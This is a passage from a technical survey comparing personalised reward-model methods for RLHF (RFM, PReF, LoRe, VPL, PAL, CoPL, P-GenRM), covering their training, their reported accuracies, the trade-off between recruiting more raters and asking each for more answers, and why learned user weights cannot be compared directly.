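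The model also extends to choices among more than two replies. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same kind of model, lets each user choose from a list. It uses the standard formula, in which the probability of choosing a reply is e^r for that reply divided by the sum of e^r over the list. With two replies, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

### How RFM, PReF and LoRe differ

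| | RFM | PReF | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User weights | Any numbers | Any numbers, with a penalty on large ones | Non-negative, summing to one |
| Source of the features | A language model with K outputs | A language model with K outputs | A linear layer on a frozen reward model |
| Start of training | Pretrained language model | Factorised table of answers | Pretrained reward model |
| Number of features in the tests | Several settings, often 32 | 6 or 8 | Chosen from 2 to 50 by validation |

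RFM is the simplest version. Barreto and colleagues replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1, a two-billion-parameter language model, with one output per feature and trained the model by standard gradient descent.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this joint training can be unstable. The loss depends on weights multiplied by features, so it isn't convex in the two together, and different random starts can end in different solutions. If all weights and features start at zero, neither ever changes, because the update to each is proportional to the other.

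To address this, PReF starts with a table that has one row per user and one column per pair of replies, with each answer recorded as 1 or 0. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table with a few underlying patterns, gives K numbers for each user and K for each pair. PReF trains the feature network to predict the numbers for each pair, then refines the features and weights together on the logistic loss. Over ten training runs, performance varied much more without this initialization, particularly for new users.

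PReF also penalises large user weights during training. The units of the features are arbitrary, so without a penalty either the features or the weights can grow very large. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this growth hurt performance. The penalty sets the overall scale, but other arbitrary choices in the learned features remain, and these matter when comparing people.

The table of answers is useful only if different people judge the same pairs. In PRISM, each participant judged replies in their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the participants and had 50 simulated users judge each pair. This gave about 110,000 answers, roughly 3% of the full table. Their study with volunteers used features learned from the 84 simulated users, so none of PReF's features came from real people's choices. Community Alignment could supply some pairs that different real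 people have judged.

To find out what the features represented, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the main directions in which the features varied and gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring replies in each. GPT-4's labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had assigned to the simulated users. This was a favourable test because the researchers had also prompted a language model to write replies with those traits. Real people's preferences may not separate into features that are so easy to name.

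LoRe changes less of the underlying model. Bose and colleagues start with an existing reward model and keep it frozen. This model turns each prompt and reply into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns only a linear layer that combines them into K "basis rewards", which serve as the features. The training loss is averaged over each person's answers and then summed across people, so someone who answered 500 queries counts no more than someone who answered 5.

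LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. LoRe therefore cannot use Ben's weight of −0.5 on shortness, and needs a basis reward that is higher for longer replies to represent his taste. If people can like or dislike any mix of K features, LoRe needs at least K + 1 basis rewards to represent all their preferences. Barreto and colleagues note that the constraint slightly limits the preferences the model can express.

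The constraint also helps when answers are scarce. No weight can exceed one, so LoRe avoids the infinite estimates that an unconstrained model can produce when all of a person's answers agree.

### Too few or too many features

A model with a single feature can give people only two rankings of the replies, one the reverse of the other, or no preference at all. Ana and Ben agree that warmth is good but disagree about shortness, so one feature can't represent both of them. More generally, a model with too few features merges tastes that vary separately across people.

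If there are as many features as raters, the network can give each rater a private feature instead of learning shared ones. Barreto and colleagues warn that this may amount to a separate reward model for each rater. Such features can predict those raters' choices well but other people's poorly. Extra features also mean that more weights must be estimated for each new user from the same few answers.

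Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of features on their simulated version of PRISM, with 40 answers from each new user. Accuracy improved little beyond six features. They could predict this from the table of answers using singular value decomposition, which ranks the patterns in the table by strength. The strengths levelled off at about six patterns. This method could save researchers from training a separate model for every candidate number of features.

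Six may be too few for real people, who varied more than their GPT-4o counterparts in Kirk and colleagues' study. The best number also depends on the length of the questionnaire, since 40 answers from a person can support more weights than 10 can.

In RFM's tests, 13 formulas determined the simulated users' choices, but the model did best with at least 32 learned features. With that many, its accuracy barely fell as the users became more diverse. Because the network had to learn its own features, it may have needed several imperfect ones to capture what a single formula measures exactly. The number of learned features is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many distinct tastes people have.

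Bose and colleagues choose the number of basis rewards by cross-validation. They train LoRe with different numbers, from 2 to 50, and keep the one that best predicts answers set aside from training. For a system meant to serve new people, the most relevant validation answers come from users whose answers weren't used to train the features, because private features could still improve predictions for the original raters.

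### More answers or more raters

A researcher who can afford 10,000 comparisons has to decide how many people to recruit and how many comparisons to ask of each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with this choice. Suppose m raters each give n answers. For a model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

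The gap is the difference between the model's average loss on these answers and its expected loss over the whole population, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's answers, averaged over people. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from person to person.

Only V_within is divided by n. Asking the same raters more questions measures more precisely how well the model fits them, but provides no information about people outside the sample. The bound approaches a fixed value above zero as n grows, but shrinks to zero at a rate of about 1/√m as m grows.

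The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, with illustrative values of 0.04 for V_within and 0.01 for V_between.

| Raters | Answers from each | Total answers | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Collecting ten times as many answers from the same raters barely improves the bound, while using ten times as many raters cuts it by about three quarters. With 1,000 answers in total, the best plan according to the formula is to get each answer from a different rater.

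Taken literally, that plan would leave a personal reward model with nothing to learn from. If Ana-like and Ben-like people each answer one query, their data look the same as data from identical people who choose at the population's average rates. Only repeated answers from the same person show which preferences go together. The formula doesn't account for this because it covers how well researchers can measure a given model's loss, not how easily they can find a good model.

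A second bound covers the model that training selects. It has a similar form, but g also includes the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model that training could have chosen. A more flexible model therefore needs more data, though the logarithm keeps the increase moderate. Distinguishing between users can also reduce V_between. A pooled model fits the majority well and the minority badly, so its average loss varies widely between people, whereas personal models can fit both groups.

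### RFM on simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested these ideas with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and replies with about 61,000 training comparisons. They replaced its original preferences with the choices of their formula-based users. Each user either likes or dislikes each of 13 properties, such as a reply's share of vowels, so there are 8,192 possible users. They did not give RFM the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the choices.

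In the standard setup, 60 simulated raters supplied the training answers, and each liked any given property with probability 0.7. The researchers then adapted the model to 500 users whose answers had played no part in training. The table gives the accuracy of the model with 32 learned features on new comparisons from these users. Guessing would score 50%, and a perfect model would score 100% because these users never make mistakes.

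| Model | Answers from each new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0 | 62.6% |
| RFM | 1 | 54.8% |
| RFM | 5 | 58.9% |
| RFM | 10 | 70.5% |
| RFM | 30 | 76.6% |
| RFM | 90 | 79.0% |
| Pooled features, new last layer | 10 | 62.9% |

RFM was clearly better than the pooled model after ten answers but still worse after five. With only five answers, many combinations of likes and dislikes explain the choices equally well. A system that switched to personal weights after the first answer would therefore serve these users worse than one that didn't personalise.

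The last row tests whether the features have to be learned from data that identifies each rater. Barreto and colleagues trained a pooled model, froze it, and fitted a new final layer for each held-out user. This did no better than the pooled model. They conclude that features learned without regard to the rater don't capture how people differ. But the new layer had 1,024 weights per user and RFM had 32, so the number of weights could account for part of the difference between them.

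They also tried a version of Park and colleagues' method, which learns a small neural network and the users' weights on top of a frozen language model. It scored 55.4% after 10 answers and 57.1% after 100, below the pooled model both times. On a different test, with four raters who had all contributed to training, RFM scored 61.6% and variational preference learning 61.5%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance at predicting a user's next choice from ten past choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the models did not use the examples and instead applied their default criteria for a good reply, which have little to do with vowels or adverbs. For a user who always chose the more helpful reply, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten.

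The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to judge impartially and as objectively as possible, and presented the past choices as examples of the task rather than as one person's tastes. The result is weak evidence about what a language model could do with a clearer prompt, and it doesn't cover newer models.

RFM also improved the choice of replies. For each test prompt, Barreto and colleagues generated 40 replies with two larger Gemma models. They then used RFM, adapted with 30 answers, and the pooled model to select one reply each. The simulated users more often gave RFM's choice the higher score, and its advantage grew with the number of replies available.

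As the theory predicts, RFM's accuracy on held-out users rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, with about the same number of answers from each. When the raters came from a population with different tastes from the held-out users, both models got worse, the pooled model much more so.

The gains were less consistent when other reward models acted as the users. Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models on UltraFeedback and ten on another dataset, PersonalLLM. They trained RFM on all but one of these models and adapted it to the remaining model with 50 answers. RFM matched or beat the pooled model and the new-last-layer version in most cases, though some comparisons showed no advantage.

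Unlike the earlier users, each of these reflected the averaged preferences of many people, which makes them more alike. There were also fewer of them, with only seven or nine to learn from. Barreto and colleagues expect larger gains with the real individuals behind those averages. That is plausible if real people differ more, but they also answer less consistently, which would make their weights harder to estimate.

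### LoRe on held-out users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on one dataset with simulated users and two with real people. They compared it with a pooled model trained on the same frozen numbers, and with two other personalisation methods, variational preference learning and PAL. PAL represents each user as a point and predicts their choices from that point. The table shows accuracy for held-out users, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

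| Dataset | Answers from each new user | Pooled model | Better of the two other methods | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 answers per rater | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 answers per rater | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

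The PersonalLLM users suit LoRe especially well because they have the structure it assumes. Bose and colleagues created each user by averaging the scores of ten reward models, with random non-negative weights that summed to one. They also compared each user's favourite reply with their least favourite, which makes the choices easier to predict. The results show that LoRe can recover this weighted-average structure when it exists.

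In the Reddit data, paid workers chose between two summaries of a post. Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers with at least 50 answers, split them into two groups of 20, and used one group to learn the basis rewards. LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.2 percentage points when each of those workers supplied 100 answers, but by only 2.4 when each supplied 150. The gap shrank mostly because the pooled model improved with more data, so part of LoRe's initial advantage may have come from using a small dataset more efficiently. With only 20 people in each group, the results are also weak evidence of how far the basis rewards extend to other kinds of people.

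PRISM had many more people, with 643 to learn from and 643 held out, but fewer than four training answers from each on average. LoRe was 10 points more accurate than the pooled model and did as well on new users as on those who had helped train it. This is surprising because RFM could not match the pooled model with five answers from a new user. LoRe's constraint on the weights probably helps, because even a badly weighted average of good basis rewards can predict choices fairly well.

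For the same reason, the 10-point gain may not all come from personalisation. Bose and colleagues don't report how accurate LoRe would be if every new user received the same average weights, or another user's weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain on PRISM depends on each person's own answers. They do show that the answers help, since LoRe's accuracy on new users rises steadily as those users give more answers, while the two other methods improve much less.

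### Starting new users from shared weights

RFM's poor accuracy after one to five answers has a natural remedy, which is to start each new user with weights that suit people in general. *Personalize at Test Time*, which applies the idea to image generation, writes each user's weights as

w_u = G + b_u.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) adds a personal deviation b_u to the shared weights G and penalizes large deviations. A user who has answered nothing has a deviation of zero and gets the shared weights. As the user answers more comparisons, the answers can outweigh the penalty and move the user's weights away from G. Training alternates between fitting the users' weights with the features fixed and updating the features with the weights fixed. The mixture prior of Puech and colleagues also describes how people's weights vary.

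*One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains shared starting weights that can be adapted quickly to each user. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, repeats two steps. For each user in a small batch, it first takes one or a few gradient steps from the starting weights, using some of that user's answers. It then adjusts the starting weights and the basis rewards so that the adapted models predict better. RFM's training, by contrast, fits the raters' weights over thousands of updates, although a new user will supply only a handful of answers. Barreto and colleagues point out that if training includes adaptation, their bound also covers accuracy on new users after adaptation.

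When users start from shared weights, as with CODuel's prior, a new user's first weights come mostly from other people's data, so Ana and Ben would still have similar weights after two answers each.

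## Representing a person by a group, a latent code or a written profile

Factorised models such as RFM and LoRe describe each person by a few weights fitted to that person's answers. Other methods use descriptions that are quicker to produce or easier to read. Some assign the person to a group of similar people, some compute a list of numbers called a latent code from the person's answers, and some write a profile in words. With any of these methods, a model can hold a different description of every user and still score replies the same way for everyone, so it's important to check that the description affects the rewards.

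### Sorting people into groups

A group method fits a few reward models, one for each group of people. The groups aren't known in advance, so the algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose reward model makes their answers most probable, then refits each group's model to its members' answers.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten queries in which one reply is a unit shorter than the other and both are equally warm. Ana picks the shorter reply eight times and Ben picks it four times. The algorithm starts with two arbitrary groups, one with a weight of 0.5 on shortness and the other with 0. The table shows the log-likelihood (minus the total logistic loss) of each person's answers under each group's model. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

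| Person | Shorter reply chosen | Group 1 (weight 0.5) | Group 2 (weight 0) | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | −5.74 | −6.93 | Group 1 |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | −7.74 | −6.93 | Group 2 |

Refitting then moves the two weights to 1.39 and −0.41, close to Ana's and Ben's true weights of 1.5 and −0.5. With many users, the algorithm repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

Expectation-maximisation is a softer version that calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group. Here Ana belongs to group 1 with probability 0.77 and Ben with probability 0.31, and each person's answers count towards each group in proportion to these probabilities. The first refit gives weights of 0.78 and 0.00, and later rounds move them further apart. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) used this method to train two reward models on 60 simulated users, then assigned new users to one of the two.

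The algorithm needs very few answers from a new person, because it only has to pick a group. If the groups have Ana's and Ben's weights, a single answer to the (2, −1) query from earlier sections identifies the right group 92% of the time.

The method works badly for people who fall between groups. Dan's weights are 0.5 on shortness and 1.0 on warmth, halfway between Ana's and Ben's, so he is indifferent on the (2, −1) query. Ana's group model predicts that he will choose option A 92% of the time, and Ben's predicts 8%. Soft assignment doesn't solve this. If Dan answers ten such queries and happens to choose A six times, the algorithm assigns him to Ana's group with 99% probability. Only an even split, which has a 25% chance, would leave him in the middle. The probability measures how likely Dan is to belong to each group, assuming he belongs to one, rather than how much he resembles each.

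In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided real people, 21 workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, into two groups. They describe Park and colleagues' assignment rule, discussed above, but formed the groups from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model had learned for each worker. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper gives no error bars and describes the work as preliminary.

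The embeddings themselves are weak evidence of groups. Each embedding has eight numbers, and the highest similarity the paper lists between two workers is 0.80. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and if the embeddings were random, about one of those pairs would reach 0.80 on average.

A better test would score each group's model on the other group's answers, and repeat the analysis with workers sorted at random. If the groups are real, each model should predict its own members' answers best, and models for the original groups should predict better than models for the random ones.

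### Computing a code from a person's answers

A latent code gives each person a position in a continuous space instead of assigning them to a fixed group. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which trains two networks together. PReF, RFM and LoRe were compared with VPL in earlier sections.

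The first network, the encoder, takes in a person's answers, each consisting of two replies and which one the person chose. It outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the person's code z. These describe a bell curve of possible values instead of a single point, and the curve can be wide when the answers leave the person's tastes unclear. The second network, the decoder, is the reward model. It takes a prompt x, a new reply y and a code z drawn from the bell curve, and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

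Training maximizes

average of log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) − β × KL.

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, where σ is the logistic function. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's bell curve is from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For each number in the code, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), where μ and σ² are now the curve's mean and variance. It is zero only when the curve matches the prior. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to memorise each person's answers, and β sets the penalty's strength.

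The trained encoder computes a new user's code in one pass, without further fitting. In the language-model tests, the encoder used between two and eight answers.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two types of simulated user, one that always chose the more helpful reply and one that always chose the more honest reply, according to GPT-4's scores. After the researchers removed pairs on which both types agreed, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices and the pooled model 49.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers given to the encoder, but fell to the pooled model's level when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user. This is good evidence that the rewards in that experiment depended on the code.

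The codes can also produce rewards on very different scales for different users. Poddar and colleagues therefore tested a version that replaces a reply's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other options, which always lies between 0 and 1.

### When the decoder ignores the code

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often stops personalising. The encoder outputs the prior as every user's code, the decoder doesn't use the code, and every user gets the same rewards. This is called posterior collapse, because the posterior (the bell curve computed from a person's answers) becomes the same as the prior.

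The penalty makes collapse possible, but it is probably not the main cause. Suppose Ana's code is a single number with mean 1 and variance 0.25, and Ben's has mean −1 and the same variance. The KL term is 0.82 for each. Kim and Kim set β between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so the penalty, which is β times the KL term, would be at most about 0.00002. On the (1, 0) query, knowing who is answering reduces the average loss from 0.67 to 0.57, so an informative code would lower the loss by far more than the penalty adds.

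Kim and Kim instead suggest that noisy answers and complicated texts make it hard for the encoder to learn a useful code, while the decoder can predict many choices from the replies alone. When the decoder doesn't use the code, nothing counteracts the penalty, so even a tiny one pulls the code back to the prior.

They use three checks for collapse:

- They count the active units, the numbers in the code whose means vary noticeably across users.
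- They reverse all of a person's answers and compute the code again. In a collapsed model the code stays the same, and in a working one the mean changes sign.
- They replace the person's code with random noise from the prior. If the predictions are just as good, the decoder isn't using the code.

Their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds the second check to the training. For each user it creates an imaginary user with every choice reversed, and penalises the encoder unless the two users' codes have opposite means and similar variances. It also allows the code's distribution to be more complicated than a bell curve and lets the code's influence on the reward vary by user. The table shows the results for the larger of their two language models, again with simulated users.

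| Types of user | Pooled model | VPL | VPL's active units | SPL | SPL's active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every value of β tested, and SPL gained about five percentage points. With two types, most of VPL's code was active, but VPL was only as accurate as the pooled model. Active units therefore show that the encoder responds to people's answers, but not that the code improves predictions. The reversal check is weaker evidence for SPL than for VPL, because SPL's training rewards passing it.

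*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports posterior collapse in VPL, in two simulated robot environments. But there the encoder began to output invalid values instead of numbers. This is a failure of the calculation rather than a case of the decoder ignoring the code, and it is easy to notice.

### Prototypes and similar users

PAL gives Dan a place between the groups. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent each person by an ideal point in a learned space and assume that people prefer options closer to their point. If a is the person's ideal point and x_A and x_B are the positions of the two options, then the chance of choosing A rises with

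‖x_B − a‖² − ‖x_A − a‖² = ‖x_B‖² − ‖x_A‖² + 2a · (x_A − x_B).

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the ideal point to B minus the squared distance from the ideal point to A. On the right, a appears only in the last term, where it works like a set of user weights on the differences between the options. PAL is therefore close to a factorised model, with an extra term that is the same for everyone.

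Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared points called prototypes. Suppose the only dimension is reply length, with prototypes at 100 and 300 words. Someone with equal weights on both has an ideal length of 200 words, so they prefer a 180-word reply to one of 100 or 300 words. A group model would have to place this person at either 100 or 300 words. But a person who likes 500-word replies is outside the range of the prototypes. PAL can't place their ideal length above 300 words, so it would wrongly predict that they prefer a 300-word reply to a 500-word one.

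A new user's answers only have to determine the K mixing weights. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, using more prototypes required more answers from each person, and using several with too few answers could make predictions worse.

With one prototype (K = 1), everyone has the same ideal point, so comparing this setting with larger values of K shows whether more prototypes help. On an image dataset where the researchers had added artificial differences in taste, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. On the Reddit summaries, judged by real workers, PAL scored 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

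Chen and colleagues attribute this result to the data. The workers followed strict instructions, and the people who ran the study kept only workers who agreed with them often enough. That may well have removed much of the variation between workers. However, LoRe beat its pooled model on comparisons from the same project, so some differences probably remained that PAL didn't capture.

Recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, often predict a person's tastes from people who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models. It links users to replies in a graph, using one kind of link for replies a user chose and another for replies they rejected. A neural network repeatedly updates each user's embedding from the replies they judged, and each reply's embedding from the users who judged it. Two users who never judged the same reply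 can still influence each other's embeddings through a third user who shares judged replies with both. Each user's final embedding selects one of eight small add-ons to a language model, and the model with that add-on scores replies for that user.

For a new person, CoPL averages the embeddings of earlier users who chose some of the same replies. Each earlier user u gets a weight proportional to

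exp(γ_u / κ), where γ_u = Σ log σ(s_u(chosen) − s_u(rejected)).

Here s_u is u's predicted score for a reply, the sum runs over the new person's answers, and κ controls how much extra weight the best matches get in the average. γ_u is the same log-likelihood as in the table for Ana and Ben, so the method works like soft assignment with each earlier user as a group of one.

The researchers simulated 10,000 users of two or four types. With four types and 16 answers from each new user, CoPL predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, PAL 57.1%, the pooled model 55.7% and VPL 54.0%. An unweighted average of the same earlier users scored 59.9%, so most of CoPL's gain came from finding people who had chosen the same replies. The test was favourable because each new user had about 2,500 earlier users of the same type. A person with unusual tastes would get an average of the closest people available, even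 if they were not very similar. Nothing would indicate that the match was poor, because the weights always sum to one.

Like PReF, CoPL needs different people to judge the same replies, so PRISM's separate conversations don't suit it.

Choi and colleagues then split the two-type dataset's test pairs into those where both types agreed and those where they disagreed. The pooled model was right on 74.5% of the agreed pairs and 49.9% of the disputed ones. VPL scored 72.7% and 50.3%, so it did no better than guessing on the disputed pairs, where personalisation should help. CoPL's accuracy on the disputed pairs was close to that of reference models trained separately for each true type.

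### Profiles and rubrics in words

A language model can also write a description of what a person seems to like and use it to judge replies. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) infers one persona from a user's past choices and adds it to the prompt of the model that compares replies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that a single persona is too rigid, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation.

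P-GenRM therefore writes a new description for each prompt. It takes in the prompt, the candidate replies, a limited number of the user's past choices and any preferences they have stated. It writes a persona and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each reply on those criteria. For Ana, it might give 70% of the weight to brevity and 30% to warmth. A reply that scored 8 for brevity and 4 for warmth would get 6.8, and one that scored 4 and 9 would get 5.5.

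The training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers have filtered them. It then learns by reinforcement, with a reward of

0.5 × coverage + 1 × correctness.

Coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's explicit preferences, which are sometimes synthetic. Correctness is 1 if the reply the user chose gets the higher score. The last stage adds increasingly difficult examples and drops the coverage term.

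P-GenRM can also evaluate the same replies several times, a technique called test-time scaling. It writes m evaluations based on the user's own history and n based on the histories of similar users. To find similar users, it sorts everyone's written preferences into 50 clusters, called user prototypes, and searches the cluster nearest the user. The final score is the average of the m evaluations plus the average of the n, so the similar users always count for half, however many there are.

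The table shows accuracy on real people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena). All the models are built on an eight-billion-parameter language model. The standard errors are about 2 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 point or less for PRISM.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
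| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 from the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model on both datasets. The pooled model learned from unfiltered data, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap.

The last row is the best evidence that P-GenRM uses personal information. When P-GenRM averaged eight evaluations based only on similar users' histories, it scored 6 to 8 points lower than with a single evaluation based on the person's own history. On PRISM, it also did worse than the pooled model. The benefit of adding similar users to a person's own evaluations is less certain, since 32 evaluations based on the person's own history did almost as well as the mixture.

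P-GenRM's advantage over the pooled model may not come entirely from personalisation, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before scoring, while the pooled model outputs a single number. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving P-GenRM the history of a different user, chosen at random. A profile may also be plausible but have little effect on the scores, so they could edit one criterion in it and check whether the scores change accordingly.

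Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on unfamiliar questions with little history from each user, by having it rank replies from six language models. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a model about 30 times larger. In each of the three subject areas, the two models differed by 0.057, the smallest possible change in this correlation with six items. P-GenRM was ahead in two areas and behind in the third. Language models had also produced the "correct" order, so this is weak evidence about new human users.

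### Choosing a representation

| Representation | Answers from a new person | Person with unusual tastes | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | One or a few | Gets the nearest group's reward | Replies that each group's model ranks highly |
| VPL code | 2 to 8 in the language-model tests | May get an unreliable code | Numbers with no fixed meaning |
| PAL point | More as prototypes are added | Represented only if between the prototypes | Mixing weights, once someone has interpreted the prototypes |
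| CoPL embedding | 8 or 16 in the tests | Gets an average of poorly matched people | Which earlier users matched |
| P-GenRM profile | A limited history of choices | Can be described if words capture the taste | The persona, criteria and weights |

A written profile is the only one of these that Ana could read and correct herself. Her own description of what she wants can also help predict her choices. In a preliminary test on PRISM, o3 correctly predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the user and 64.0% after inferring a persona. Adding the participants' own instructions and ratings of what mattered to them raised this to 66.2%.

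A direct test of every method in the table is to replace each person's description with someone else's and measure how far accuracy falls. The result depends heavily on the test pairs. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 90% of pairs, all like the (1, 2) query, and disagree on the rest, all like (2, −1). A model is right 92% of the time with the correct descriptions and 84% with the descriptions swapped, while a pooled model that guesses on the disputed pairs is right 88% of the time. On the disputed pairs alone, accuracy is 92% with the correct descriptions, 8% with them swapped and 50% for the pooled model.

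## When two people's learned components can be compared

Swapping two people's weights shows whether the weights affect a model's predictions. Comparing the weights directly is harder, because each one applies to a learned component, such as a feature, a basis reward or an expert (one of several small reward models inside a larger one), and the choice of components is partly arbitrary. The fitted weights alone are therefore not enough to show that Ana and Ben have unrelated tastes, or that they disagree mainly about one feature.

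### Different weights with identical predictions

In a factorised model such as RFM or PReF, a person's reward is w_u · φ, their weights times the shared features. Let A be any invertible matrix with K rows and K columns. If a researcher multiplies everyone's weights by A and the features by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of A's transpose, then

(A w_u) · (A⁻ᵀ φ) = w_uᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ φ = w_u · φ.

The weights and features can change together in ways that leave every person's reward for every reply the same. Collecting more comparisons can't determine which version is right, because both give the same reward function. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute PReF's problem with very large weights or features to this ambiguity.

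If A = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], written row by row, then multiplying by A adds twice each person's second weight to their first. The first matching feature is still shortness, and the second becomes warmth minus twice shortness.

| | Original version | After multiplying by A |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Shortness; warmth | Shortness; warmth − 2 × shortness |
| Ana's weights | (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Ben's weights | (−0.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
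| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0 | 0.94 |
| Ana chooses A on the (1, 0) query | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Ben chooses A on the (1, 0) query | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of weights. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Changing the features takes Ana's and Ben's weights from perpendicular to nearly the same direction, without changing what either would choose. In the new features, the (1, 0) query becomes (1, −2), so Ana's reward difference is still 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 and Ben's is still 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5.

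Ben's first weight is especially misleading because it is now 2.5, even though the first feature is still shortness and Ben still prefers longer replies. A weight gives the effect of raising one feature while the others stay fixed. To keep the new second feature fixed, a reply that gets one unit shorter must also get two units warmer, and Ben likes that combination. So even when a feature has a correct label, such as the labels GPT-4 wrote for PReF, the meaning of its weight also depends on the other features.

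Penalising large weights doesn't remove all of this freedom, because rotating everyone's weights leaves their lengths unchanged. A 45-degree rotation of the original weights gives Ana (0.71, 1.41) and Ben (−1.41, 0.71). Their cosine similarity is still 0, but Ana's larger weight has moved from the first feature to the second, and Ben's from the second to the first.

Some relationships hold for any choice of A. Dan's weights lie halfway between Ana's and Ben's, and his new weights, (2.5, 1.0), are still halfway between theirs. Two people with identical weights in one version also have identical weights in every other. But two people with identical rewards can have different weights when the learned features overlap. If two features both measure shortness, weights of (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) give the same rewards, and small differences in people's answers can determine which weights a person gets.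 This is a practical concern for models with many learned features, such as RFM.

If each person has their own network, as in Katz and colleagues' driving study, a different matrix could apply to each person, so even identical weights would not show that two people have the same preferences.

### Comparing rewards instead of weights

A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing what the models predict. Choose a set of pairs, compute both people's reward differences on every pair, and compare those. If Δ_a and Δ_b are the reward differences for persons a and b on one pair, a suitable measure is

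similarity = Σ Δ_a Δ_b / √(Σ Δ_a² × Σ Δ_b²),

where each sum runs over all the pairs. This is the cosine similarity of the reward differences instead of the weights. Multiplying by A doesn't change it, and it also works for models that have no user weights, such as VPL or P-GenRM.

The similarity between two people's rewards depends on the pairs of replies used to measure it. On the two queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), Ana's reward differences are 1.5 and 0.5, Ben's are −0.5 and 1.5, and their similarity is 0. Adding the query (1, 2), on which both strongly prefer the same reply, raises it to 0.71. Adding (2, −1) instead, on which they strongly disagree, lowers it to −0.71. Unlike the dependence on the choice of A, this one reflects their actual tastes, since Ana and Ben agree about some replies and disagree about others. Anyone claiming that two people have similar tastes therefore needs to state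 which pairs the claim is based on, ideally pairs like those the two will meet in use.

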